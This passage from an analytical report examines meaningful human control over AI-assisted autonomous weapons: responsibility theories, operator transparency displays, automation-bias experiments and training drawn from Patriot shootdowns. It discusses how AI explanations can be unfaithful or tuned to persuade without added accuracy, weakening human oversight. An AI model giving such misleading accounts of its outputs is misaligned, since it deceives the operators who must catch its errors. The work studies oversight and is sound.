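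### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the same theory of responsibility as Schwarz but are much more optimistic. They treat the weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, and they set two conditions for that whole process to be under meaningful human control.

The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were near the target. The system has to hold its fire when children are there, and it must not report children when there are none. As in Nozick's test for knowledge, it must respond correctly in the actual situation and also be such that it would respond correctly if the facts were different. The system can track the reasons of its operator, its designers or legislators. Those reasons can be bad, so a system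 can be under control and still serve a bad purpose.

The other condition, tracing, is that the outcome leads back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots whose collision-avoidance system stops them from doing the right thing may be responsible if they failed to check it beforehand. If no check by the pilots could have revealed the problem, the engineers may be responsible. The aim is to avoid responsibility gaps, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

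Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the moment of attack, so a lack of time then does not by itself make control impossible. But the six munitions clearly fail the tracking condition. The commander wants to spare civilian vehicles, and about half of the attacks hit one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may need only reasonable reliability, but errors in about half of attacks are hardly reasonable. Even with perfect labels, the munitions would sometimes fail the condition. If a bus stops beside an army truck, the commander has a strong reason not to attack, but the munition cannot respond to that reason.

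A more accurate weapon might pass, but someone would have to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and tests can demonstrate this only for conditions like those tested. Their account therefore works better as a description of what control would be than as evidence that people have it.

Tracing depends on knowledge in the same way. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of civilian vehicles in tests, so the commander expected the mission to hit one. Unfamiliar ground then raises the rate to 2%, and the mission hits 20. The drunk driver knew that drinking was dangerous, but this commander had been given good test results. Unless someone skipped a check, an investigation may find that everyone involved acted reasonably. It may also take a long time. Schwarz points out that investigators needed years to explain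 the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms took 600 points off an American share index within minutes.

An army can always name a responsible person in advance, but this doesn't give that person foresight. Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a soldier who is neither bad nor mad, but whose role in a decision system has been so reduced that they are no longer aware of the situation or able to act on it. Such soldiers may take the blame, but Devitt does not consider them responsible.

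### Compared with which human?

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does exactly what he intends. Real soldiers are often tired and frightened, and they often make mistakes. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, report that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, and that nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan resulted from people misidentifying targets.

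Training does not reliably correct cognitive biases. Heller describes a 1993 experiment by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath, in which naval officers judged how threatening approaching aircraft were in six 18-minute scenarios. The officers ignored base rates and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

Heller also cites automation bias, quoting Schwarz on it, but sees unreliable supervision as a reason to stop relying on supervisors, while Schwarz sees it as a reason to doubt the weapons. Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea from Mary Cummings. Before combat, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this rested, away from danger and with time to think.

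Like other ways of moving control into planning, certification eases the cognitive and temporal limits but does much less about the epistemic one. Even without stress or time pressure, an official can't tell how a classifier will respond to a kind of truck that nobody included in the tests.

Heller's comparison of soldiers and machines is also lopsided, because he judges soldiers by their record and weapons partly by what they may become. He writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than people ever have. Trabucco and Heller are more careful, saying that nobody has systematically compared the two and that machines might never catch up. They propose listing the mental tasks that each kind of attack requires, measuring how well soldiers and machines perform them, and mapping where each does better. Until someone does this, neither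 side has much basis for a general claim.

The machine may turn out to be better, like the improved classifier that hit one civilian vehicle unaided instead of about four. It would be perverse to choose the original classifier just to keep its operator useful. But hitting fewer civilian vehicles does not settle who is accountable for the one that the improved classifier hits. Heller quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks accountability is a stronger argument for human control than the quality of human decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, likewise separate the human roles of catching errors, being accountable and exercising moral judgement.

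Heller replies that soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and that nobody goes to prison for it, because a war crime requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. A gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists. This is convincing as a point about criminal guilt, but answering for an attack also means explaining it and correcting whatever caused it. A soldier who fired at an ambulance can describe what he saw, while the record of the munitions' mission may contain only a label and a confidence score.

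How clearly someone is responsible for the attacks depends mostly on what people knew before launch. A commander who sends the original munitions, knowing that they will hit about 20 civilian vehicles, can hardly call the result an accident. If the munitions hit 20 when everyone had good reason to expect one, it is much harder to say who is responsible. Better average performance doesn't remove this difficulty, because the average comes from past conditions and the attack takes place in new ones.

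### Three weapons in three places

A ship's automatic gun on the open sea is the easiest case for human control. Schwarz says the Phalanx is so fast that it is very hard to control, which is true of the individual shots. But the captain chooses when to switch on the automatic mode, and the gun there fires at almost exactly what the captain wants it to. The captain therefore has meaningful control over its use, and responsibility for a mistake can usually be traced to the decision to switch it on. Closer to an airport, or with friendly aircraft returning, the captain would have much less control. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado were defending themselves against what looked like a missile.

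An anti-vehicle weapon in open desert is a harder case. Suppose the commander sends the six munitions to an area with 20 military vehicles and only 10 civilian ones. If the test results hold, the munitions will make an average of 19 correct nominations and 0.2 false ones per mission, or about one civilian vehicle hit every five missions. A commander can weigh that risk before launch, even if the operator can't stop any of the attacks.

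But the test results may not hold in desert heat, and the vehicles may move. At 60 kilometres an hour, a lorry covers 40 kilometres during the 40-minute mission. If a convoy of 100 civilian lorries drove into the area, the munitions would hit two of them on average. The commander would need results from tests in similar desert, a recent count of vehicles and a way to know who was approaching.

The choice of target class also matters. Trabucco and Heller imagine a parked civilian truck, loaded with building supplies, in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and that it is civilian, and establish that it isn't carrying ammunition, which would make it a lawful target. Cameras might be enough for everything except the cargo. A commander who limited the munitions to tanks would avoid that problem, because a tank is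 a military objective whatever it is carrying.

That solution does not work for a weapon that seeks out individual fighters in a city, because no directive could describe in advance what everyone there will be doing. Whether a person is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing and why, and it can change within seconds, as when a fighter surrenders. Trabucco and Heller describe a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles in a place where enemy forces have attacked before. The attacker has to recognize that the women are not digging a fighting position and that the sickles are not rifles.

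A much larger share of nominations would also be wrong. Suppose a classifier recognised fighters as well as the munitions recognise military vehicles, and searched a district of 100,000 people, of whom 100 were fighters. It would make 95 correct nominations and 1,998 false ones, so about one in 22 would be right. An operator would have to correct nearly all of them, one at a time, while the people moved about. Soldiers misidentify people too, as Heller would point out. But a soldier who is unsure can sometimes wait, call out or move for a better view, and nobody has shown that a machine can already do better in such a place.

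### The version that survives

People can sometimes meaningfully control a weapon that uses AI. The ship's captain can, and so can the commander in the desert if the predictions are good. The three limits do not always occur together, and people who plan an attack have time that the operator lacks.

A narrower claim still holds. Nobody meaningfully controls an attack if its rightness depends on facts that people cannot predict before launch, the weapon cannot detect, and the operator cannot establish in time. The weapon in the city will often attack under these conditions, and so will the six munitions in their original search area. There, nobody knows in advance which civilian vehicles the munitions will propose as targets, the classifier gives those vehicles the same label as military ones, and the operator is a second too slow even when the video shows the difference.

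The commander still controls whether the mission takes place, and knowing that about half of the nominations will be wrong is reason enough to call it off.

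## Showing operators what the weapon is doing and why

A commander may send the munitions anyway, or send an improved version, and the operator still needs some way to spot mistakes. One proposed remedy is transparency, which means telling people what a system is doing, why, and how well it works. This mainly addresses the epistemic limit, though every extra item on the screen takes time and attention.

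The word covers three different things:

- A live display shows the system's current state, what it intends to do next and how uncertain it is. The operator needs this throughout the mission, for instance to see that a munition has lost its infrared camera.
- An explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as the nomination of the farmer's truck. The operator needs it within the intervention window, and investigators may need it afterwards.
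- Documentation covers the training data, test results and known failures. The commander needs it before launch, as do the officials who buy the weapon and the lawyers who review it.

An operator can't read a test report in 15 seconds, but having read it beforehand may help them recognise conditions in which the classifier does badly. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts depend less on explanations of single outputs, because they can judge the raw data themselves, and more on knowing how a model works overall. If military operators are similar, clear video and a good grasp of the test results might help them more than a reason attached to each nomination. Some studies found that documentation in the form of model cards, which briefly describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use, reduced automation bias, but others found no effect.

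### What a display should contain

Military researchers often design displays around a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The model lists what a system should show to support each of the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating).

Level 1 is the system's current state, goals and plans. For the munitions, that might be "munition 3 will attack vehicle 12 in 15 seconds". Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan, such as "shape on the rear bed resembles a gun mount", including the constraints the system took into account. Level 3 is what the system expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and what remains uncertain. A level 3 display might show how far fragments will probably fly and that falling snow has made the identification less reliable.

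A display need not show the weapon's proposed action, its reasoning and the likely outcome together. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, notes that someone short of time may need only the action and its likely outcome. Such a display would omit the reasoning, which is what most people have in mind when they ask for transparency.

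### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

The most encouraging result comes from Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. The students completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the software recommended the wrong plan in three of the eight. Bhaskara's review gives figures that work out as follows:

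| What the display showed | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% |
| The plan and the reasons | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Neither workload nor response time increased. If the munitions' operator performed as well, which is very uncertain, the number of civilian vehicles hit would fall from about 9 with the barest display to about 4 with the fullest. The operator would also spare fewer military vehicles by mistake.

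The students had received messages about the outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions, that made the software's recommendations wrong. Once they could see the software's reasons, they could compare them with what they already knew. The munitions' operator lacks this advantage because he or she has received no message about the farmer's truck.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several later tests of the same model, which had less clear-cut results. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen, people again did best with the most information, but they took significantly longer to respond. In a simulated infantry mission, people watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. They understood and predicted the robot better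 when the display included its expected outcomes, and they did not report more workload. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further.

In another experiment, software advised people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. They were less complacent when the software gave a reason for a recommended change of route, such as dense fog ahead. Adding that the fog report was an hour old removed the improvement, perhaps because people couldn't tell whether the fog had cleared or nobody had checked since. When people also had information about both routes, giving reasons harmed those prone to complacency more than it helped anyone.

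*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment with a more worrying result. In it, 131 students each completed 200 missions in which software recommended one of two unmanned vehicles and was right 75% of the time. They had up to 25 seconds to decide. The fuller display included a graph of every factor the software had considered, so if the software had overlooked the rain, the graph had no rain symbol. With this display, students decided faster, reported less workload and accepted more of the right advice, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

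This half of the improvement is less useful for the munitions, because the operator doesn't have to do anything to accept a correct nomination and is there to reject the wrong ones.

About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. These labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. That isn't very surprising, because when there are only two options, following advice that is 60% likely to be right is still better than rejecting it. A confidence label helps if it leads someone to look more closely and they can find the error, or if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The second condition holds for the munitions, since a commander might well want the operator to abort at 60%. But this works only if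 the scores are accurate, unlike those of the Air Force's targeting program.

Designers might instead let operators decide how much to see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies. People chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, but were no more accurate than with a fixed display. A fixed fuller display did not improve accuracy in these studies either, although it did when the team combined them with its earlier experiments. Telling people to be careful may not help. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants with poorly calibrated trust were told to take their time and check the display, but this did not make them more accurate.

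### Do explanations improve decisions?

These displays mixed several kinds of information. Researchers outside the military have studied explanations more directly, partly because people and AI often work together less well than one might expect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of earlier experiments (106, according to MIT Sloan). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination was more promising where people alone outperformed the AI.

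Explanations meant to show people when to overrule a machine have had disappointing results so far. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

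None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In the groups with explanations, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, though this finding was exploratory. The pattern is much like the one with the students and their unmanned vehicles, although these participants weren't experts and no lives depended on their answers.

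Explanations can make people who use an AI more accurate, but they don't always. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first tested 27 people on visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. In a later study, 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone.

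Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. This is probably because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the argument and find the step that fails. A visual pattern is harder to check against a paragraph of text. Even with the logic questions, people who saw explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. Each group also had only 20 people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a much smaller benefit. Explanations made people 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points better at following right advice and overriding wrong advice.

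Identifying a truck from above seems more like the puzzle than the logic question. The operator has to compare a reason given in words with a picture from a moving camera, and the picture may not show the answer.

### Several drones explaining themselves at once

The operator also has six munitions to watch. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a study in which 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience watched 90-second recordings of a drone search. Drones changed their behaviour on their own, for example by flying lower in mist, and explanations for the changes appeared on the screen.

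Among the online workers, median perceived workload was 66 and 72.5 in the two recordings with a single event, and 74 in a recording with two events where neither drone misread anything. It rose to 86 and 84.5 in two other recordings, where two drones reacted at once and one of them had misread the scene. "Things happening too fast" was the most common complaint. Longer explanations were probably not the main cause of the higher workload, because the recording rated 86 had brief explanations and the one rated 84.5 had detailed ones.

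More detail seemed to reduce understanding. Of the workers given brief explanations, 64% understood both events, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. The groups were small, but the result fits the convoy experiment, in which one extra fact undid the benefit. Puscas similarly argues that in weapons, displays meant to make AI easier to understand also make the interaction more complex, which can compromise human control.

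Workers answered only 23% of the questions about the situation correctly when a drone wrongly reported a person on the ground, compared with 62.5% when a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced people also believed the false report. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their study can't quite establish this because everyone saw some explanation. It does show that people readily believe a drone's mistaken account, even when they can watch the drone's own video.

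### Explanations an operator can check

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have tried to reduce overreliance mainly by encouraging people to weigh the evidence themselves or by explaining the system so that people understand how reliable it is. An explanation of a nomination can encourage operators to weigh the evidence only if it refers to something they can look at.

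Suppose the screen outlines part of the farmer's truck and labels it "gun mount". The operator looks inside the outline, sees a conveyor for loading hay bales and aborts the attack. Now suppose the screen shows "vehicle profile consistent with enemy transport, multiple indicators, very high confidence". This sounds more authoritative but gives the operator nothing to check. The same message could appear beside a hay truck or an army truck, so it can't help the operator tell the two apart and can only make the operator more willing to let the attack go ahead.

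Designers can test an explanation by asking whether it would look different if the nomination were wrong. Marking the evidence on the image is not always enough, though. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did. An outline labelled "gun mount" around a blurry shadow may make the shadow look like a gun mount. In the same research, people were more likely to question the AI when the visual and written explanations conflicted, so there is reason to show operators the unmarked video too.

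Someone also has to use the display to check the software. The students with the graph could have found the software's errors by looking for missing symbols, but they mostly did no better than without it. Missing symbols are easy to overlook, so highlighting what the software had left out might have worked better. The experiment didn't test that.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Suppose the munitions' classifier has learned to respond to the ground, as the network in Shaya's radar experiments partly did. It nominates the farmer's truck because of the churned mud around it. A language model then writes the explanation: "six wheels, canvas cover, long chassis". All of this is true of the truck. The operator confirms the wheels and the cover and lets the attack proceed, but the classifier would have nominated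 a two-door car in the same mud.

This explanation is useless even though it passes the operator's check, because the mistake is somewhere the operator has no reason to look. Language models make the problem worse because they write fluently whether or not the answer is right. Marusich and colleagues point out that a model can make an explanation more persuasive without having more confidence in its answer. They did this in their experiment by changing only the last instruction to the model. The style of the explanations changed a great deal, but the predictions stayed the same in at least 55 of 58 cases.

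Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by blanking out parts of the image, as Shaya did with the radar network. If the classifier still outputs "military" without the wheels and cover, those features weren't the reason. To make an occlusion map, software applies this test across the whole picture, covering one patch at a time and marking the patches that change the output most. For the farmer's truck, the map would highlight the mud, giving the operator a good reason to abort.

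Such a map is closer to the real computation than a paragraph written afterwards, but people may not be able to use it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' puzzle studies, people who saw an occlusion map did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer. A completely faithful explanation wouldn't help either, because it would have to show the operator every calculation in the network. An explanation has to leave things out to be readable, and someone has to make sure during testing, well before anyone launches a munition, that it doesn't leave out the mud.

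### Secrets

The people who need the documentation may not be allowed to see it. A list of the conditions in which a classifier fails would be very useful to an enemy who wanted to hide a tank, and a copy of the network would be even more useful because it would make the network easier to fool. Suppliers also have commercial reasons to withhold information, since they may regard their training data as a trade secret and could lose the next contract if they list failures frankly.

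These are decent reasons not to publish the information, but poor reasons to keep it from the commander, who handles secrets every day. The commander needs to know how often the classifier is wrong in each kind of terrain and weather, which civilian vehicles it tends to mistake for military ones, and which conditions nobody has tested. The training images and the network's internal settings aren't necessary. An army can demand the information its commanders need as part of the contract, along with the right to have its own engineers repeat the tests, and it has the most power to do so before it buys the weapon.

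Secrecy is harder for outsiders to get around. Investigators, courts and the public may have to rely on a summary from the organisation whose attack they are examining. Secrecy also hinders independent researchers, for example when they try to find out why the ground in the military's radar images could be used to identify the vehicles.

### What transparency can reveal

Unpredictability is the easiest of the operator's four knowledge gaps to narrow. A display can show which vehicle a munition will attack next, as long as the plan doesn't change faster than the operator can read it. Faithful explanations can reduce opacity, at least enough to show that a target nomination depends on mud.

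It is harder to show operators how reliable a weapon is when conditions differ from those it was trained and tested in. Documentation helps if someone has tested the weapon in a similar place, and a display can warn that the terrain or camera angle is unlike anything in the training data. Neither can provide an error rate for conditions that nobody has tested. An operator who sees such a warning has reason to doubt every target the weapon nominates, but still can't tell which nominations to abort.

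Transparency helps least when the system lacks facts about the target, because it can show operators only what its sensors and files contain. Even a perfect display could not show what is under the farmer's tarpaulin. At Minab, though, showing the date of the target data might have prompted an officer to ask for newer images.

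## Training and education for operators and commanders

A warning that the terrain is unfamiliar is useful only to an operator who knows what to do about it. Three kinds of training might help:

- General education covers AI as a whole, such as how software learns from examples and why base rates matter.
- System training covers one weapon, including what its controls do, how it performed in tests and where nobody has tested it.
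- Failure practice makes people deal with that weapon's mistakes, usually in a simulator.

General education could ease the epistemic limit a little, because an operator who understands base rates will ask how many of the vehicles in the area are civilian. Its effect on the cognitive limit is less certain. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people who knew a little about AI changed their answers to follow its advice more often than people who knew almost nothing. System training eases the epistemic limit more than general education does, while practice with system failures is aimed mainly at the cognitive limit.

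Practice can also make operators faster. If it cut the munitions operator's decision time from 6 seconds to 4, an abort would just fit into the 15-second window, though some aborts would still come too late when nominations overlap.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets did the same aircraft-identification task as in the earlier nine-country survey, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

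Automation bias was measured in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds.

These percentages seem to be shares of all the easier AI rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

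The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the researchers counted nearly nine in ten of those rounds as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so most of them probably already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, so it is weak evidence that cadets reject good advice too readily.

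The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, which is a better sign that their trust was well calibrated. The comparison group changed its answers at nearly the same rate under both descriptions.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy may select applicants who are already hard to mislead. The public classified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but young people from nine countries may differ from American cadets in many ways the researchers did not measure.

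The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since people don't need to know about technology to recognise an aircraft. But chatbots became common in those years, and using them could well have changed how readily people believe a machine.

Even if West Point did cause the difference, its lessons about AI may not be the reason. Cadets scored much higher than the public on the researchers' index of AI background, but in the adjusted analysis that score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Military training in decision-making, or simply taking the task seriously, might matter more.

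The cadets were not serving operators, and the survey took them about 12 minutes. It also had no rounds in which the AI failed to raise an alarm, so it could not measure errors of omission.

### Practising with failures

Experiments in which researchers control the training are better evidence of its effects. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 23 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the software could fail, and for about half of them it did fail during training, giving no alarm for two of the ten faults.

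Everyone then worked with the software for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the first group had learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

At the end of the experiment, the software gave a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students across both groups accepted. Practice with missed alarms made no difference. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when no alarm sounded. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed them. An operator who has practised aborting attacks on farm trucks may therefore still not notice a bus pulling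 up beside a real army truck.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a larger experiment with the same kind of task. They randomly assigned 88 students to groups, and the software gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave all the students a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had already seen the software fail, 2 accepted this diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

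The early failure also had a lasting effect on how carefully people checked. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still checked nearly everything they needed to. This suggests that people can keep a habit of checking without staying suspicious. However, the longest sessions lasted only about two hours, and operators may work with a weapon for years.

Checking is not always enough. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, 4 of the 5 could not recall them correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the software's diagnosis, but the real flow was much lower. In the same way, the munitions' operator could open the second sensor's image and look at the hay bales without registering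 them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since practice with automation failures made errors much rarer but did not end them. The experiments also used faults that a careful person could detect from the readings, and practice can't teach anyone to detect an error that doesn't show on the screen.

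### What the US Army learned from Patriot

After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army asked its research laboratory to study the crews' performance. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that an Army board of inquiry had criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. A trainee could perform every step of a drill correctly without understanding the air battle. The board also called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

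The training was also short. An American officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months, with as little as four on the job. Israel's Patriot officers needed at least 31 months, including service in a unit, and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either length is right, and time alone would not have been enough. Much of the practice in Patriot units was what Hawley and colleagues call free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without an expert to explain their mistakes. Crews also start to recognise a scenario after about three uses, and then they learn to beat the exercise instead of learning to fight.

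According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army later accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught crews how to query the computer's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it mostly added new material to old courses. Crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of software upgrades, similar errors still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

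This is largely a personal account by Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, and it doesn't show how much the changes reduced errors. He still recommends long, hands-on training with difficult cases, but is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job. He writes that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

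A later Army project tried to teach judgement more directly. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, built a desktop program in which soldiers defend friendly forces in an invented conflict in the southeastern United States. It presents the kinds of events that experienced crews said would force a decision. Soldiers reported significant improvement in 6 of 11 areas, but their own ratings are weak evidence that they would catch a false alarm. The project showed that an army can give soldiers practice in judgement without simulating a weapon's secret capabilities, which should make it easier to provide.

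### When the weapon changes

Operators predict what a system will do from a mental model, their own picture of how it works. Suppose the munitions' operator has learned over many missions that the classifier mistakes civilian trucks in churned mud for military ones. Engineers then retrain the classifier, which now handles mud well but makes the same mistake on wet roads. The operator keeps doubting correct target nominations in mud and trusting wrong ones on wet roads, and may do worse than a newcomer with no expectations.

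The second Patriot shootdown shows how a mental model can fail after a much smaller change. After the first shootdown, commanders began keeping launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. When the radar then reported a missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed them to fire, and one launched a missile that destroyed an American F/A-18. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

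When American air traffic controllers move to a different centre, they have to repeat their on-the-job training, though experienced ones may finish sooner. An army could treat a major software update to a weapon the same way, by telling operators which errors have changed and testing them on the new version before they supervise it. This would be impractical if engineers updated the classifier every week. The army would then have to accept either less frequent updates or operators who don't know how the current version behaves.

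### Rare errors and fading skills

An operator would have to watch about 50 missions, or more than 33 hours, to see 50 of the improved classifier's false nominations. An instructor could present 50 in a simulator in an afternoon, but an operator who sees that many errors may come to expect them and become too suspicious of the classifier.

Most of the operator's doubts about the improved classifier are mistaken, so acting on all of them would wrongly spare almost five military vehicles for each civilian one saved. If training raised the operator's accuracy at identifying vehicles by eye from 80% to 95%, that number would fall to about one. Training therefore has to make operators better at recognising vehicles, not just more willing to doubt the classifier's label. However, the video may not show enough detail for anyone to reach 95%.

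Simulators also can't reproduce failures that nobody has discovered yet. Hawley and colleagues point out that even known failures stop surprising crews who have rehearsed them often enough, and the exercise can become routine.

Operators may lose skills that the software makes unnecessary. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 students, those whose software carried out the repairs did not get better at controlling the system by hand, unlike the other groups, but their ability to diagnose faults did not decline significantly. The researchers suspect that the effects would be larger over months or years. As a precaution, the munitions' operators could regularly identify vehicles with the labels switched off.

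### When overriding the machine is risky for the operator

Amoroso and colleagues want training to build "reflective skepticism" as well as familiarity with procedures, for instance by correcting expectations inflated by marketing. They also warn that people may accept a recommendation only when it fits what they already believe, including their stereotypes. An operator who questions only surprising recommendations might let through every mistake that looks plausible.

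Operators also learn from how their superiors treat them. Training them to be sceptical of the software won't change much if overriding it is riskier for their careers than following it. Following it can also put a career at risk. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

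If either aborting or attacking by mistake can end a career, operators will probably choose whichever is easier to defend. Commanders can reduce this pressure by reviewing both kinds of mistake in the same way, and by not judging operators on how many targets they approve. Hawley and colleagues point to air traffic control and nuclear submarines, where organisations study near misses as warnings. Engineers should likewise be told about near misses with autonomous weapons, such as when an operator aborts an attack on a hay truck with one second left.

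### A curriculum for operators

For the six munitions, operators would need to learn:

- how to identify vehicles from above without the software, including in bad weather and when they are partly covered
- how often the classifier is wrong in each kind of terrain, what it confuses, and which conditions nobody has tested
- why the share of correct nominations falls when there are more civilian vehicles
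- what each mode and control does, and what the munitions do if the radio link fails
- how to handle each known type of failure, with separate practice for false nominations and for dangers that trigger no warning, such as the bus

Examiners should use scenarios that trainees haven't seen, run at the pace of real operations, and include some long runs of correct target nominations. They should count both the civilian vehicles hit and the military ones wrongly spared, since a trainee who aborted every attack would otherwise get a perfect score. They could also stop the simulation and ask what was on the screen, as Manzey and colleagues did, to find out which trainees had looked at the information without taking it in.

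A short exam provides little evidence about rare mistakes. By the statistical rule used earlier for the classifier, catching 30 false nominations in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that a trainee misses fewer than about one in ten. Operators would also have to retake the exam regularly and after major updates. Israel's Patriot crews took periodic practical exams, and anyone who failed automatically came off alert duty.

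### A curriculum for commanders

Commanders need less practice with the controls and more with test reports, which they have time to read before a mission. They would need to learn:

- how to estimate the number of false nominations from the classifier's error rates and a count of vehicles
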